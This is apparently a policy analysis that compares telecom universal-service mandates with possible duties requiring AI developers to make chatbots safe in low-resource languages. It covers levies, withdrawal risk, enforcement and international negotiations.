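Suppose a company has 900 city customers who cost £10 each to serve and 100 remote customers who cost £55 each. Everyone pays £15. The company makes £4,500 in the city and loses £4,000 on remote customers, for a profit of £500. A competitor with no obligation to serve remote customers then enters the city and charges £12. If 300 customers leave, the company makes only £3,000 in the city and loses £1,000 overall. Raising its price would drive away more city customers. Matching the £12 price would keep all 900, but the city profit would fall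 to £1,800 and the remote loss would rise to £4,300.

In 2012 a competitor later called Whistl began delivering business letters in parts of London, and then in Manchester and Liverpool, where addresses are close together. In January 2014 Royal Mail announced wholesale prices that would have penalised customers who also delivered letters themselves in only some areas. Whistl stopped delivering letters itself in 2015. Ofcom fined Royal Mail £50 million in 2018 for abusing its dominant position, and the courts upheld the decision. A real threat to the universal service had given Royal Mail an excuse to discourage competition illegally. Royal Mail has since lost far more letters to email than it lost to Whistl.

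Regulators can preserve a cross-subsidy by protecting a monopoly, as many countries once did for postal services, or replace it with a levy that competitors also pay. If they open the market but leave one company with the entire service obligation, that company will probably ask for a lower standard or a higher price.

### Mobile licences in Germany, France and Brazil

Mobile operators cannot run a network without radio frequencies, so governments can attach build-out mandates to the licences to use them. Germany did this effectively in 2010, when it auctioned frequencies suited to long-distance rural coverage. In each state, operators had to reach 90 percent of the people in listed places with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants before they could use the frequencies in larger towns, and so on up to the cities. They met the requirement throughout the country by about the end of 2012.

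Germany's next mandate set a deadline instead of a build-out sequence. Under the 2015 licences, each of the three operators had to offer fast mobile broadband to 98 percent of households nationally, and 97 percent in every state, by the start of 2020. All three missed some of their targets, and Telefónica was furthest behind. The regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, set new dates during 2020 and threatened penalty payments. Telefónica reported reaching the household targets by the end of that year.

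A new operator, 1&1, did much worse under licences from a 2019 auction. It had to have 1,000 5G base stations by the end of 2022 and had about five. It blamed a supplier of mast sites and reached the target roughly a year late. The established operators met most of their targets but fell short on the 500 stations each had to build in places with no signal, partly because of trouble with sites and permits. The regulator opened proceedings that could lead to fines. But in 2025 it extended older licences by five years without an auction, in return for a promise to cover 99.5 percent of the country's territory from 2030.

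France had made a similar bargain, the New Deal for mobile, in 2018. The government renewed licences without an auction and gave up the money an auction might have raised. In return, the four operators agreed to upgrade nearly all their existing masts to 4G and to build up to 5,000 new sites each, many of them shared, in places that officials chose. Once the government had listed a site, an operator normally had two years to put it into service. The regulator, Arcep, wrote these promises into the licences and published regular progress reports.

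The share of French territory with 4G from all four operators rose from 45 percent at the start of 2018 to 76 percent in mid-2020, according to the national audit office, the Cour des comptes. Operators would have built some of this coverage anyway for commercial reasons, and the pandemic delayed some of the new sites. But officials mostly chose sites in places the market had not served, so these sites are better evidence of the mandate's effect than the national percentage.

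Brazil used its 2021 auction of 5G frequencies in the same way. Winning bids were worth about 47 billion reais, and the government took most of this as commitments to build instead of cash. Operators had to launch 5G in all 26 state capitals and Brasília by the end of July 2022. The regulator, Anatel, extended the deadline because equipment to prevent interference with satellite television arrived late, and all 27 cities had 5G by early October. But the initial requirement was only one station per 100,000 inhabitants, so many people in those cities still had no 5G signal.

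Brazil was less successful with rural roads. A new company, Winity, won frequencies that came with a duty to bring 4G to about 35,000 kilometres of federal highway. It needed a deal with the large operator Vivo to make the plan profitable, but the deal collapsed and Winity gave up its licence in 2023. Anatel, the regulator, had given the hardest job to a company with little experience of work on that scale, as the American regulator had done with the biggest winner in its rural auction. Anatel could offer the frequencies again, but the failure had delayed highway coverage by two years.

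### Population and territory

Germany's switch to measuring coverage by territory instead of households addresses a weakness in most coverage targets. People live close together, so an operator can reach nearly all of them while leaving much of the country without a signal.

| Area | People | Square kilometres | Masts needed | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 700,000 | 500 | 50 | €14 |
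| Farmland | 270,000 | 4,500 | 150 | €111 |
| Mountains | 30,000 | 5,000 | 250 | €1,667 |

An operator can cover 97 percent of the population with only the 200 masts in the cities and farmland, at a cost of €40 million, but this leaves half the territory uncovered. Covering 95 percent of the territory also requires 225 of the mountain masts, which raises the cost to €85 million. The extra €45 million reaches 27,000 residents if the mountain population is evenly spread.

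A population target therefore helps most people cheaply but is a poor way to help those the market leaves out. A territory target also serves travellers, farmers and rescue teams, but it can require operators to build masts on mountainsides where hardly anyone goes. France's list of chosen sites avoids some of this waste if officials choose well. An AI safety rule based on a share of users would have the same weakness as a population target, because a developer could cover 97 percent of conversations without testing in Hausa.

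### How broadband maps hid unserved homes

A mandate also needs an accurate record of who has service. Until 2022, the FCC's main broadband maps counted a whole census block as served if a company served, or could readily serve, a single address in it. A census block is often one city block, but a rural one can cover many square miles. If a cable reached only two of the 40 farms in a rural block, the map showed all 40 as served, and the other 38 could lose their chance of a subsidy.

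Companies supplied the data themselves, and the FCC did not check it closely. In 2019 the campaign group Free Press noticed that BarrierFree, a small internet provider, had claimed to offer very fast service in census blocks containing about 62 million people. The FCC had used this claim in a draft report, and after correcting it, raised its estimate of Americans without broadband from 19.4 million to 21.3 million. The new estimate still relied on the census-block rule.

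Mobile maps had similar problems. When FCC staff tested speeds while driving through areas that three operators claimed to cover, only about 62 percent of the tests reached the minimum speed shown on the maps. The FCC abandoned the subsidy programme that would have used the maps but did not fine the operators.

Congress ordered better broadband maps in 2020. The FCC's new map, published in November 2022, lists individual homes and businesses and lets residents, states and companies challenge the entries. By May 2023, corrections had added about a million locations and identified roughly 330,000 more without adequate service. The challenges worked because people could look up their own address.

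Britain's coverage data has had problems too. Ofcom's *Investigation into BT response to Connected Nations data request* (2020) found that BT had broken a legal duty to supply coverage information, some of which Ofcom needed to check who qualified for the broadband obligation. Ofcom fined BT £42,500 after a 15 percent discount for settling, according to its *Confirmation Decision*. When someone asked this year where the last 4,000 unserved homes and businesses were, Ofcom replied that the law prevented it from disclosing data that companies had supplied, so outsiders cannot easily check the figure.

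### When mandates worked

Mandates worked best where the government had something valuable to grant and could hold it back until the company delivered. German operators reached villages quickly in 2010 because they wanted to use the same frequencies in cities. France offered a similar incentive by renewing licences without an auction. Once an operator has its licence, as 1&1 did, the regulator loses much of its leverage and must rely on penalties. BT's broadband duty came with no licence or guaranteed payment, so BT had little to gain from connecting more homes.

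Like a fund's contracts, a mandate needs a target that an outsider can check. "A working 4G mast in this village by June" is better than "98 percent of households" because a resident with a phone can check it. Brazil's target of one station per 100,000 people was just as easy to check but too low.

A penalty must cost a company more than it gains by being late. Suppose the operator in the invented country puts off its €45 million of mountain masts for a year and saves 6 percent in interest, or €2.7 million. If there is an even chance that the regulator will fine it, the fine must exceed €5.4 million to make the delay unprofitable. Regulators can rarely threaten much more than a fine, since cancelling a national licence would disconnect millions of customers. French law gives Arcep a more usable threat by letting it base a fine on the number of people, square kilometres or sites an operator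 has failed to cover. The fine then rises with each village left out, and Arcep can impose it without shutting down the network.

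## Whether an obligation on AI companies would work

Telecommunications mandates worked best when a government could withhold something a company wanted, usually radio frequencies. An AI company doesn't need frequencies and can answer questions in Kano from a data centre in Iowa. In most countries, it also has no licence that the government could revoke. A government that wants to impose a similar mandate on AI companies therefore needs another source of pressure, and has to make sure that companies don't respond by dropping the languages it meant to protect.

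### Where the telecoms comparison holds

The biggest weakness in the comparison is that AI developers, unlike telephone companies, don't need a licence to operate. A telephone company also owns masts and cables that a local court can seize. It would lose the money it spent on them if it left, so it usually stays and disputes the obligation, whereas an AI developer would leave almost nothing behind. American carriers also need the FCC's permission before they stop serving a community.

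The lack of a local network also has an advantage, because the same safety work can be used in many places. A phone mast serves only the area around it, but better safety tuning in Swahili can protect speakers in Kenya, Tanzania and London at once. One country's rule can therefore help people in countries without one, although this gives each government a reason to leave enforcement to another.

The costs also differ from those of broadband. British consultants expected the most remote homes to cost £45,000 each to connect, whereas most of the cost of safety work is fixed for each language. If that work costs $500,000 a year, as in the earlier invented example, it comes to 5 cents per user in a language with 10 million users and $100 per user in a language with 5,000. That is still far less than £45,000, but a broadband cable lasts for decades, while the developer has to repeat much of the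 safety work for every new model.

Serving each extra user costs a little. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap* (Schlaepfer, 2026) uses "token tax" for the extra tokens that many low-resource languages need, which make answers slower and more expensive. A developer that charges everyone the same monthly fee may therefore earn less from a Burmese speaker than from an English speaker who asks the same questions.

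A duty on every developer would avoid Royal Mail's problem, which was that it alone had the obligation and rivals could take its profitable customers. But making ten developers do the same work in a language with 5,000 users would be wasteful. Telecoms regulators designate one company to serve a remote area, and an AI fund could similarly pay one developer to offer a safe chatbot in each very small language. Other developers would warn speakers of that language and refer them to the funded chatbot. Those speakers would have less choice, and some would ignore the referral.

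Open-weight models have no equivalent in telephone law. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and the developer cannot repair or recall those copies. A regulator could require a safety test before release and put further duties on companies that host the model, but neither measure would cover a copy on a private laptop. Lawmakers may also exempt open models. Under the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency rules did not apply to most free and open-source models unless they posed systemic risks. A similar exemption from a language duty would leave out many of the small models that charities can afford, and these are often the weakest in African languages. Local groups can at least tune an open model themselves, without depending on the developer as they would with a closed one.

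Overall, AI companies could meet an obligation more cheaply than telephone companies can, but governments would find it harder to enforce.

### When a company would drop a language

Whether a company withdraws depends partly on what it would have to give up to avoid the obligation. Suppose a country has many English-speaking users and three local languages that each need $500,000 of safety work a year. The law could apply only to languages the company offers, or it could require any company that serves the country to protect people in all three. The figures below are invented and assume that users stop using the product if it drops their language.

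| | Large country | Small country |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit from English users | $2.4 million | $240,000 |
| Yearly profit from the three local languages | $600,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of safety work in all three | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| If the duty covers only languages offered | Company drops all three and keeps $2.4 million | Company drops all three and keeps $240,000 |
| If the duty covers the country's main languages | Company does the work and keeps $1.5 million | Company leaves the country |

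Tying the duty to the whole country works in the large country because the company could avoid it only by giving up its English-speaking customers there. Germany similarly required mobile operators to cover villages before they could use new frequencies in cities. In the small country, the same rule backfires because the company withdraws, and English speakers lose the service too.

The result depends heavily on the cost of safety work. At $50,000 per language, the company would willingly do the work in the large country. In the small one, it would still drop the three languages if the law allowed, because each brings in only $20,000. Under a duty covering the whole country, it would stay and do the work, since it would earn $300,000 and spend $150,000. A regulator should find out what the work costs before choosing a rule, and a fund that covers part of that cost would make a strict rule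 much safer.

Dropping a language is also difficult. To drop Hausa, for example, a developer would need a filter that recognises and blocks it, even in messages that mix it with English. Some speakers would still get through, and the product would protect them no better than before. The law could require a model to reliably decline to answer in a language before that language counts as dropped. Deleting Hausa from a list of supported languages would then not be enough.

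### Delays and permanent losses

Companies have often held AI products back because of regulation, or said that they had. Most of the products eventually arrived.

| Product and place | What happened | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | OpenAI blocked access after a privacy order in March 2023 and restored it in April | 4 weeks |
| Google Bard, EU | Google left the EU out of a May 2023 expansion and launched there in July | 2 months |
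| Meta AI, EU | Meta paused its launch in June 2024 and released a text-only version in March 2025 | 9 months |
| DeepSeek app, South Korea | DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February 2025 and resumed them in April | 10 weeks |
| Apple's live translation through AirPods, EU | Apple launched it elsewhere in September 2025 and in the EU in December | 3 months |

These delays sometimes produced better protection. OpenAI returned to Italy with an age check at sign-up and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. In a less encouraging case, Meta's licence for its Llama models that can process images, released in September 2024, gave no rights to developers based in the EU, and the company kept that restriction for Llama 4 the following year.

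Most of these disputes concerned privacy or competition, and none concerned safety in a particular language. Companies also have an interest in blaming regulators when a product is simply late. The cases come from large or wealthy markets, which companies had good reason to return to, so they are weak evidence of whether a developer would return to a country of three million people, where it might leave without ever announcing it.

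The best comparison for a levy is Canada's Online News Act, which required large platforms to pay news publishers. Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year, but Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in August 2023, and the block was still in place two years later. News mattered more to a search engine than to a social network. An AI developer facing a levy would probably make a similar calculation when deciding whether to keep serving a language.

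If a developer releases a new model every four months and needs two more months to test each one in Hausa before offering it to Hausa speakers, they will spend half their time on an older model than English speakers use. The older model may also be less safe, since newer ones often understand small languages better. A regulator could reduce this harm by letting the developer offer the new model in Hausa as soon as a quick comparison shows that it is at least as safe as the old one, and setting a deadline for the full test.

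### Where displaced users go

People who lose access to a chatbot may find a way to keep using it or switch to another one. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italy's ChatGPT ban by tracking the activity of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose at the same time. Programmers are unusually good at finding such tools, and other people, such as a refugee with an old phone, might not manage it.

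A move to another chatbot matters most if the replacement is less safe. Suppose people ask a chatbot 1,000 risky questions in Sorani each year and it gives 80 dangerous answers. A new law requires 95 percent of answers to such questions to be harmless. If the developer complies, the number of dangerous answers falls to 50. If the developer blocks Sorani and people take 600 of the questions to an open model that gives dangerous answers to 20 percent of them, the number rises to 120.

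The law would reduce dangerous answers on average only if the chance of withdrawal were below about 43 percent:

50 × (1 − p) + 120 × p < 80, so p < 30 / 70

If people took only 250 of the questions elsewhere, they would get 50 dangerous answers, the same number as if the developer had complied. But this count leaves out the useful answers people would lose, such as help with a landlord's letter, so the acceptable risk of withdrawal is lower than the formula gives. It also leaves out that some people without a chatbot will ask a doctor or a better-informed friend, while others will get no advice at all.

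This risk is a good reason to apply the same rule to every widely used chatbot in a country, including those built on open models. It is a weaker reason to have no rule, because the law can also require developers to give several months' notice before dropping a language, so that other providers have time to prepare.

### Who could enforce a duty

A developer's home government usually has the most power over it, but the people who need protection usually live in other countries. American or Chinese regulators could inspect most leading developers, but they have little reason to work on safety in Wolof.

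A country with many users can make a foreign company cooperate. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X, which had closed its Brazilian office and refused to name a legal representative. X named one, paid its fines and was back online in October. It had roughly 20 million users in Brazil. A much smaller country could issue the same order, but X might decide that returning isn't worth the effort.

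Some developers deny that a country's law applies to them. When Italy's privacy regulator questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the Chinese company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not cover it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. App stores removed the app, but the model's open weights remained available from other sites.

South Korea tries to prevent such disputes by requiring large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative. Its AI law sets fines of up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised at least a year's grace before imposing them. A fine that small could not make a developer spend $500,000 on safety work, but a local representative gives the regulator somebody to question.

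### What existing laws say about language

The European Union has the strongest powers over AI models, but it designed them mainly to address very large harms. Companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice or in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's power to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026. The Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

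*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how these companies should identify and reduce "systemic" risks. The four it specifies are help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and large-scale manipulation. Companies have to keep assessing these risks throughout a model's life. A developer would have trouble arguing that its safeguards against weapons work if it had tested them only in English, since an attacker can write in Zulu. But an answer that recommends herbal remedies for chest pain would rarely count as a systemic risk.

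An earlier draft of the code apparently required companies to test in particular languages. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to an expectation that companies test multilingual models in all major European languages. It argued that the tools for measuring and reducing systemic risks outside English were too limited to use at scale. It proposed that companies test only the languages they claim to support and develop multilingual tests together.

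The complaint about tools was reasonable, and joint development is close to what supporters of a shared fund want. But if the duty covered only the languages a company claims to support, the company could decide how much of the duty applied to it. Even the ambitious version in this dispute was far from universal service, because it covered major European languages but left out the Arabic, Kurdish and Pashto that many refugees in Europe speak.

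Other parts of EU law address everyday harms more directly. The AI Act requires the data used to develop high-risk systems to suit the geographical and behavioural setting in which people will use them. These systems include some that help officials assess asylum applications, so a developer could hardly rely on English data alone. The rule does not cover the chatbot an applicant uses on her own phone.

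The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to consider regional and linguistic differences when they assess risks. The act could cover some chatbots. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the 45 million at which the stricter duties can apply. If it did cover them, the Commission could challenge a risk assessment that ignored Polish, but the act doesn't require answers in Polish to meet a particular safety score.

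India has more languages to protect and fewer binding rules on AI. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary measures. However, its data protection law of 2023 requires companies to let users read privacy notices in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the constitution. A legislature can therefore require foreign technology companies to support a list of languages, though translating a notice is far easier than making a model safe in each language. South Korea's AI law focuses on telling people when they are dealing with AI, labelling generated content and managing the risks of powerful or high-impact systems. It has no separate safety standard for Korean.

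Quebec has the closest legal model for parity. Its Charter of the French Language requires software to be available in French, with technical characteristics at least equivalent to those of other versions, unless no French version exists. That exception allows untranslated software to stay on the market, but it would also let an AI company avoid the requirement by never officially offering French. A law on chatbots would therefore need a firmer definition of a French version.

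### What the UN Dialogue concluded

An international agreement could give weaker governments a common rule to enforce. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, produced a summary, but the meeting led to no binding commitments.

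The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas of emerging agreement that the chairs saw. Delegations broadly accepted that AI could help development if countries built the capacity to use it, that large gaps in computing power, data and skills remained, that human rights and children needed protection, and that no government or company could govern AI alone. The first area mentions linguistic implications, but none of the four contains a duty to make AI equally safe across languages.

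One of the chairs was more direct in the closing session. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the chair warned that most of the world's 7,000 languages still lack the groundwork AI would need to include their speakers properly. The chair also said that countries already had principles but lacked "practical mechanisms", and urged them to return in 2027 with specific commitments.

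Access is the most likely subject for such commitments. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), three legal scholars compared delegations' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China never mentioned human rights. The scholars concluded that universal access to AI, and the ability to set conditions on it, was the one recurring theme that could deliver some commitments.

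That is encouraging for a universal service agreement but less so for safety, because governments could promise access in every language without making the answers any safer. Supporters of a safety standard would do better to define access as a service that meets a minimum safety standard than to seek a separate treaty on language rights.

The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its chairs will try to reach common understandings on priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that including every country gives the UN its legitimacy but also makes it hard for them to agree on anything beyond the minimum they will all accept.

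### Malaysia's levy and American trade pressure

A small or medium-sized country that acts alone may face pressure from both the developer and the developer's home government. Malaysia makes communications companies pay 6 percent of certain revenue into its universal service fund. In October 2025 CCIA, an American industry association, asked in *Malaysia's Barriers to U.S. Digital Service Suppliers* (2025) for cloud and data-hosting companies to be exempted from the fund and other telecoms-style duties.

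On 26 October, Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States that would exempt American social media and cloud companies from the 6 percent contribution, according to the Malaysian technology site SoyaCincau (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade including cybersecurity* confirms that the exemption was in an annex. In the same week, the United States obtained assurances from Cambodia that it would not impose digital services taxes or discriminate against American online services, and preliminary assurances of the same from Thailand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Pushes for a US-Led Digital Economy That’s Free of Tariffs* (2025).

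Malaysia never ratified the agreement, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*, and in February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the tariffs it was based on. Malaysia's trade minister called the deal "null and void" in March, then appeared to back away from that, Fulcrum reports. At that point neither government had given formal written notice to end the agreement, so its legal status was unclear, according to RANE (2026).

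In the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025), Malaysia agreed not to impose digital services taxes, or similar taxes, that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". An AI levy with a high revenue threshold, meant to spare start-ups, might fall almost entirely on American companies and so invite a complaint. A safety minimum for all chatbots would be easier to defend in a trade dispute, because a footnote preserves Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest. Regulators could still demand an algorithm's source code for a specific investigation. The agreement's ban on requiring companies to share technology to do business does not apply to government procurement.

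### Public contracts and local data as bargaining power

Schlaepfer proposes that language communities use the purchasing power and data they already control. When a government buys AI services, it could make investment in local languages a condition of the contract. Archives, public broadcasters and cultural institutions also hold text and recordings that developers may want, and the government could let a developer process this material only if the developer promised to improve both performance and safety in the language. Schlaepfer cites the licences that media companies already sell to AI developers as evidence that access to data has value.

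Olofsson would tighten the procurement condition by having governments refuse to buy any system that has not been shown to be reliable in the language the public uses. Such a rule needs contracts large enough to pay for the testing. A good test set in one language might cost $250,000, the top of the Lacuna Fund's range. That is 12.5 percent of a $2 million contract, but more than the full value of a $200,000 one. Ten East African health ministries with $200,000 each could buy together and ask for one set of Swahili tests. They could also require the developer to use the same safety tuning in its free chatbot, so that people outside the clinics benefit.

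A data bargain has a different weakness, which is that a government cannot easily take the data back. A developer could train a model on forty years of Hausa radio, miss its safety target and still keep the benefit. The broadcaster would be wiser to release the recordings in stages and check the model's safety before each one. The broadcaster also needs recordings that the developer can't find elsewhere. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, refused to sell its language recordings to an American data company and used them to build its own speech recognition. But OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model on more than 1,300 hours of Māori audio from the web.

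Iceland got results even though it has little commercial power and its language has fewer than 400,000 speakers. Its president led a delegation to OpenAI in 2022, and about 40 volunteers then helped train GPT-4 to write better Icelandic. Iceland had skilled engineers, a rich collection of digital text and a government that cared about the subject. OpenAI also gained favourable publicity, which it would not gain from helping a fiftieth small country. The work concentrated on language quality, so it is stronger evidence that a small country can get a developer's attention than that it can obtain equal safety.

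Schlaepfer sees the UN Dialogue as a place to build coalitions before deals are made elsewhere. Coalitions would help most where a language crosses borders. In the invented example, ten small countries that shared three languages would together be worth as much to the company as the large country, so the company would have a reason to stay. But the countries would have to keep to a common position, and a developer could offer one of them a better deal to break away.

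A stateless community needs an ally with money or legal power. Sorani speakers have one in the Kurdistan Regional Government, which runs schools and hospitals in northern Iraq and could put conditions on the AI services it buys. European governments that receive Kurdish refugees have more bargaining power. If the EU required protection in the languages people in Europe actually use, and not only in its 24 official ones, Sorani speakers would benefit because companies want access to its market of about 450 million people.

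Communities may also have some legal claims. At a panel recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #254 The Human Rights Impact of Underrepresented Languages in AI* (2024), the lawyer Gustavo Fonseca Ribeiro suggested that protections for traditional knowledge could become a basis for communities' rights over their data. Nidhi Singh, a researcher at India's National Law University Delhi, proposed treating language as a matter of accessibility, so that existing laws would apply. A court or legislature would have to accept either idea. Singh's proposal fits sign language users best, because accessibility law mostly protects disabled people.

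Singh also described what can happen when a company promises access without a quality standard. When she and her colleagues tried ChatGPT in smaller Indian languages such as Assamese and Kannada, it eventually began repeating Bollywood dialogue. ChatGPT nominally included those languages but was of little use to their speakers. Newer models write both languages much better, but a company could still satisfy a badly written contract with a similarly poor product in a language with less text.

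### Comparing the instruments

The judgements below assume a country with a moderately large market. In a very small market, any legal duty would be harder to enforce and more likely to make companies withdraw.

| Instrument | Who is protected | Cost | Enforceability | Risk of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity duty | Speakers of every served language, but only relative to the best-served one | High, and rises as English improves | Low, because small gaps are hard to measure | High |
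| Minimum standard with tiers | Everyone from the gravest harms, and speakers of larger languages from more | Moderate | Good for clear-cut harms, poor for general advice | Moderate, mainly in the smaller languages of the full tier |
| Levy and fund | Speakers of funded languages, if developers use the results | About $29 million a year for tests in 100 languages, plus administration | Good where companies report local revenue, but cannot force them to retune | Low if the levy is small |
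| Procurement condition | People who use publicly bought services | Moderate, mostly paid by taxpayers through the contract | High, because the buyer can withhold payment | Low, since a company can decline the contract and stay |
| Data-access bargain | Speakers whose institutions hold valuable data | Low for the government, moderate for the developer | Moderate, and weak once the developer has the data | Very low |
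| Mandatory disclosure | Buyers and critics directly, ordinary users indirectly | Low to moderate | High for missing reports, lower for misleading ones | Low, although companies may claim fewer languages |

A parity duty has the strongest fairness argument but is the least likely to work in practice. It would require the most effort in the languages that earn companies the least money, and a developer could comply by blocking languages where its safeguards are weak or by letting safety in English get worse. The duty would be more workable for protections that cost little to extend, such as crisis helplines or the block on sexualised images that X switched on only where the law required it.

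A tiered minimum is a better candidate for a general law because its narrow lowest tier limits the cost of continuing to serve a small language, and a fund could pay much of that cost. The EU, India or Brazil could probably enforce it on companies with many customers there. Those companies might then use the improved model everywhere, which would protect speakers in countries that could not enforce the rule themselves. They could also limit the improvement to users where the law applies, as X did with its images, but keeping a less safe Swahili model for Tanzania after fixing the one for Kenya would save them almost nothing.

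Procurement and data bargains are the most realistic options for a country without that kind of market. A ministry can put a safety condition in its next contract without passing a law or persuading other governments. Neither option helps people whose government buys no AI services in their language or doesn't want them protected. For them, what the EU or India decides may matter more than anything their own government does.
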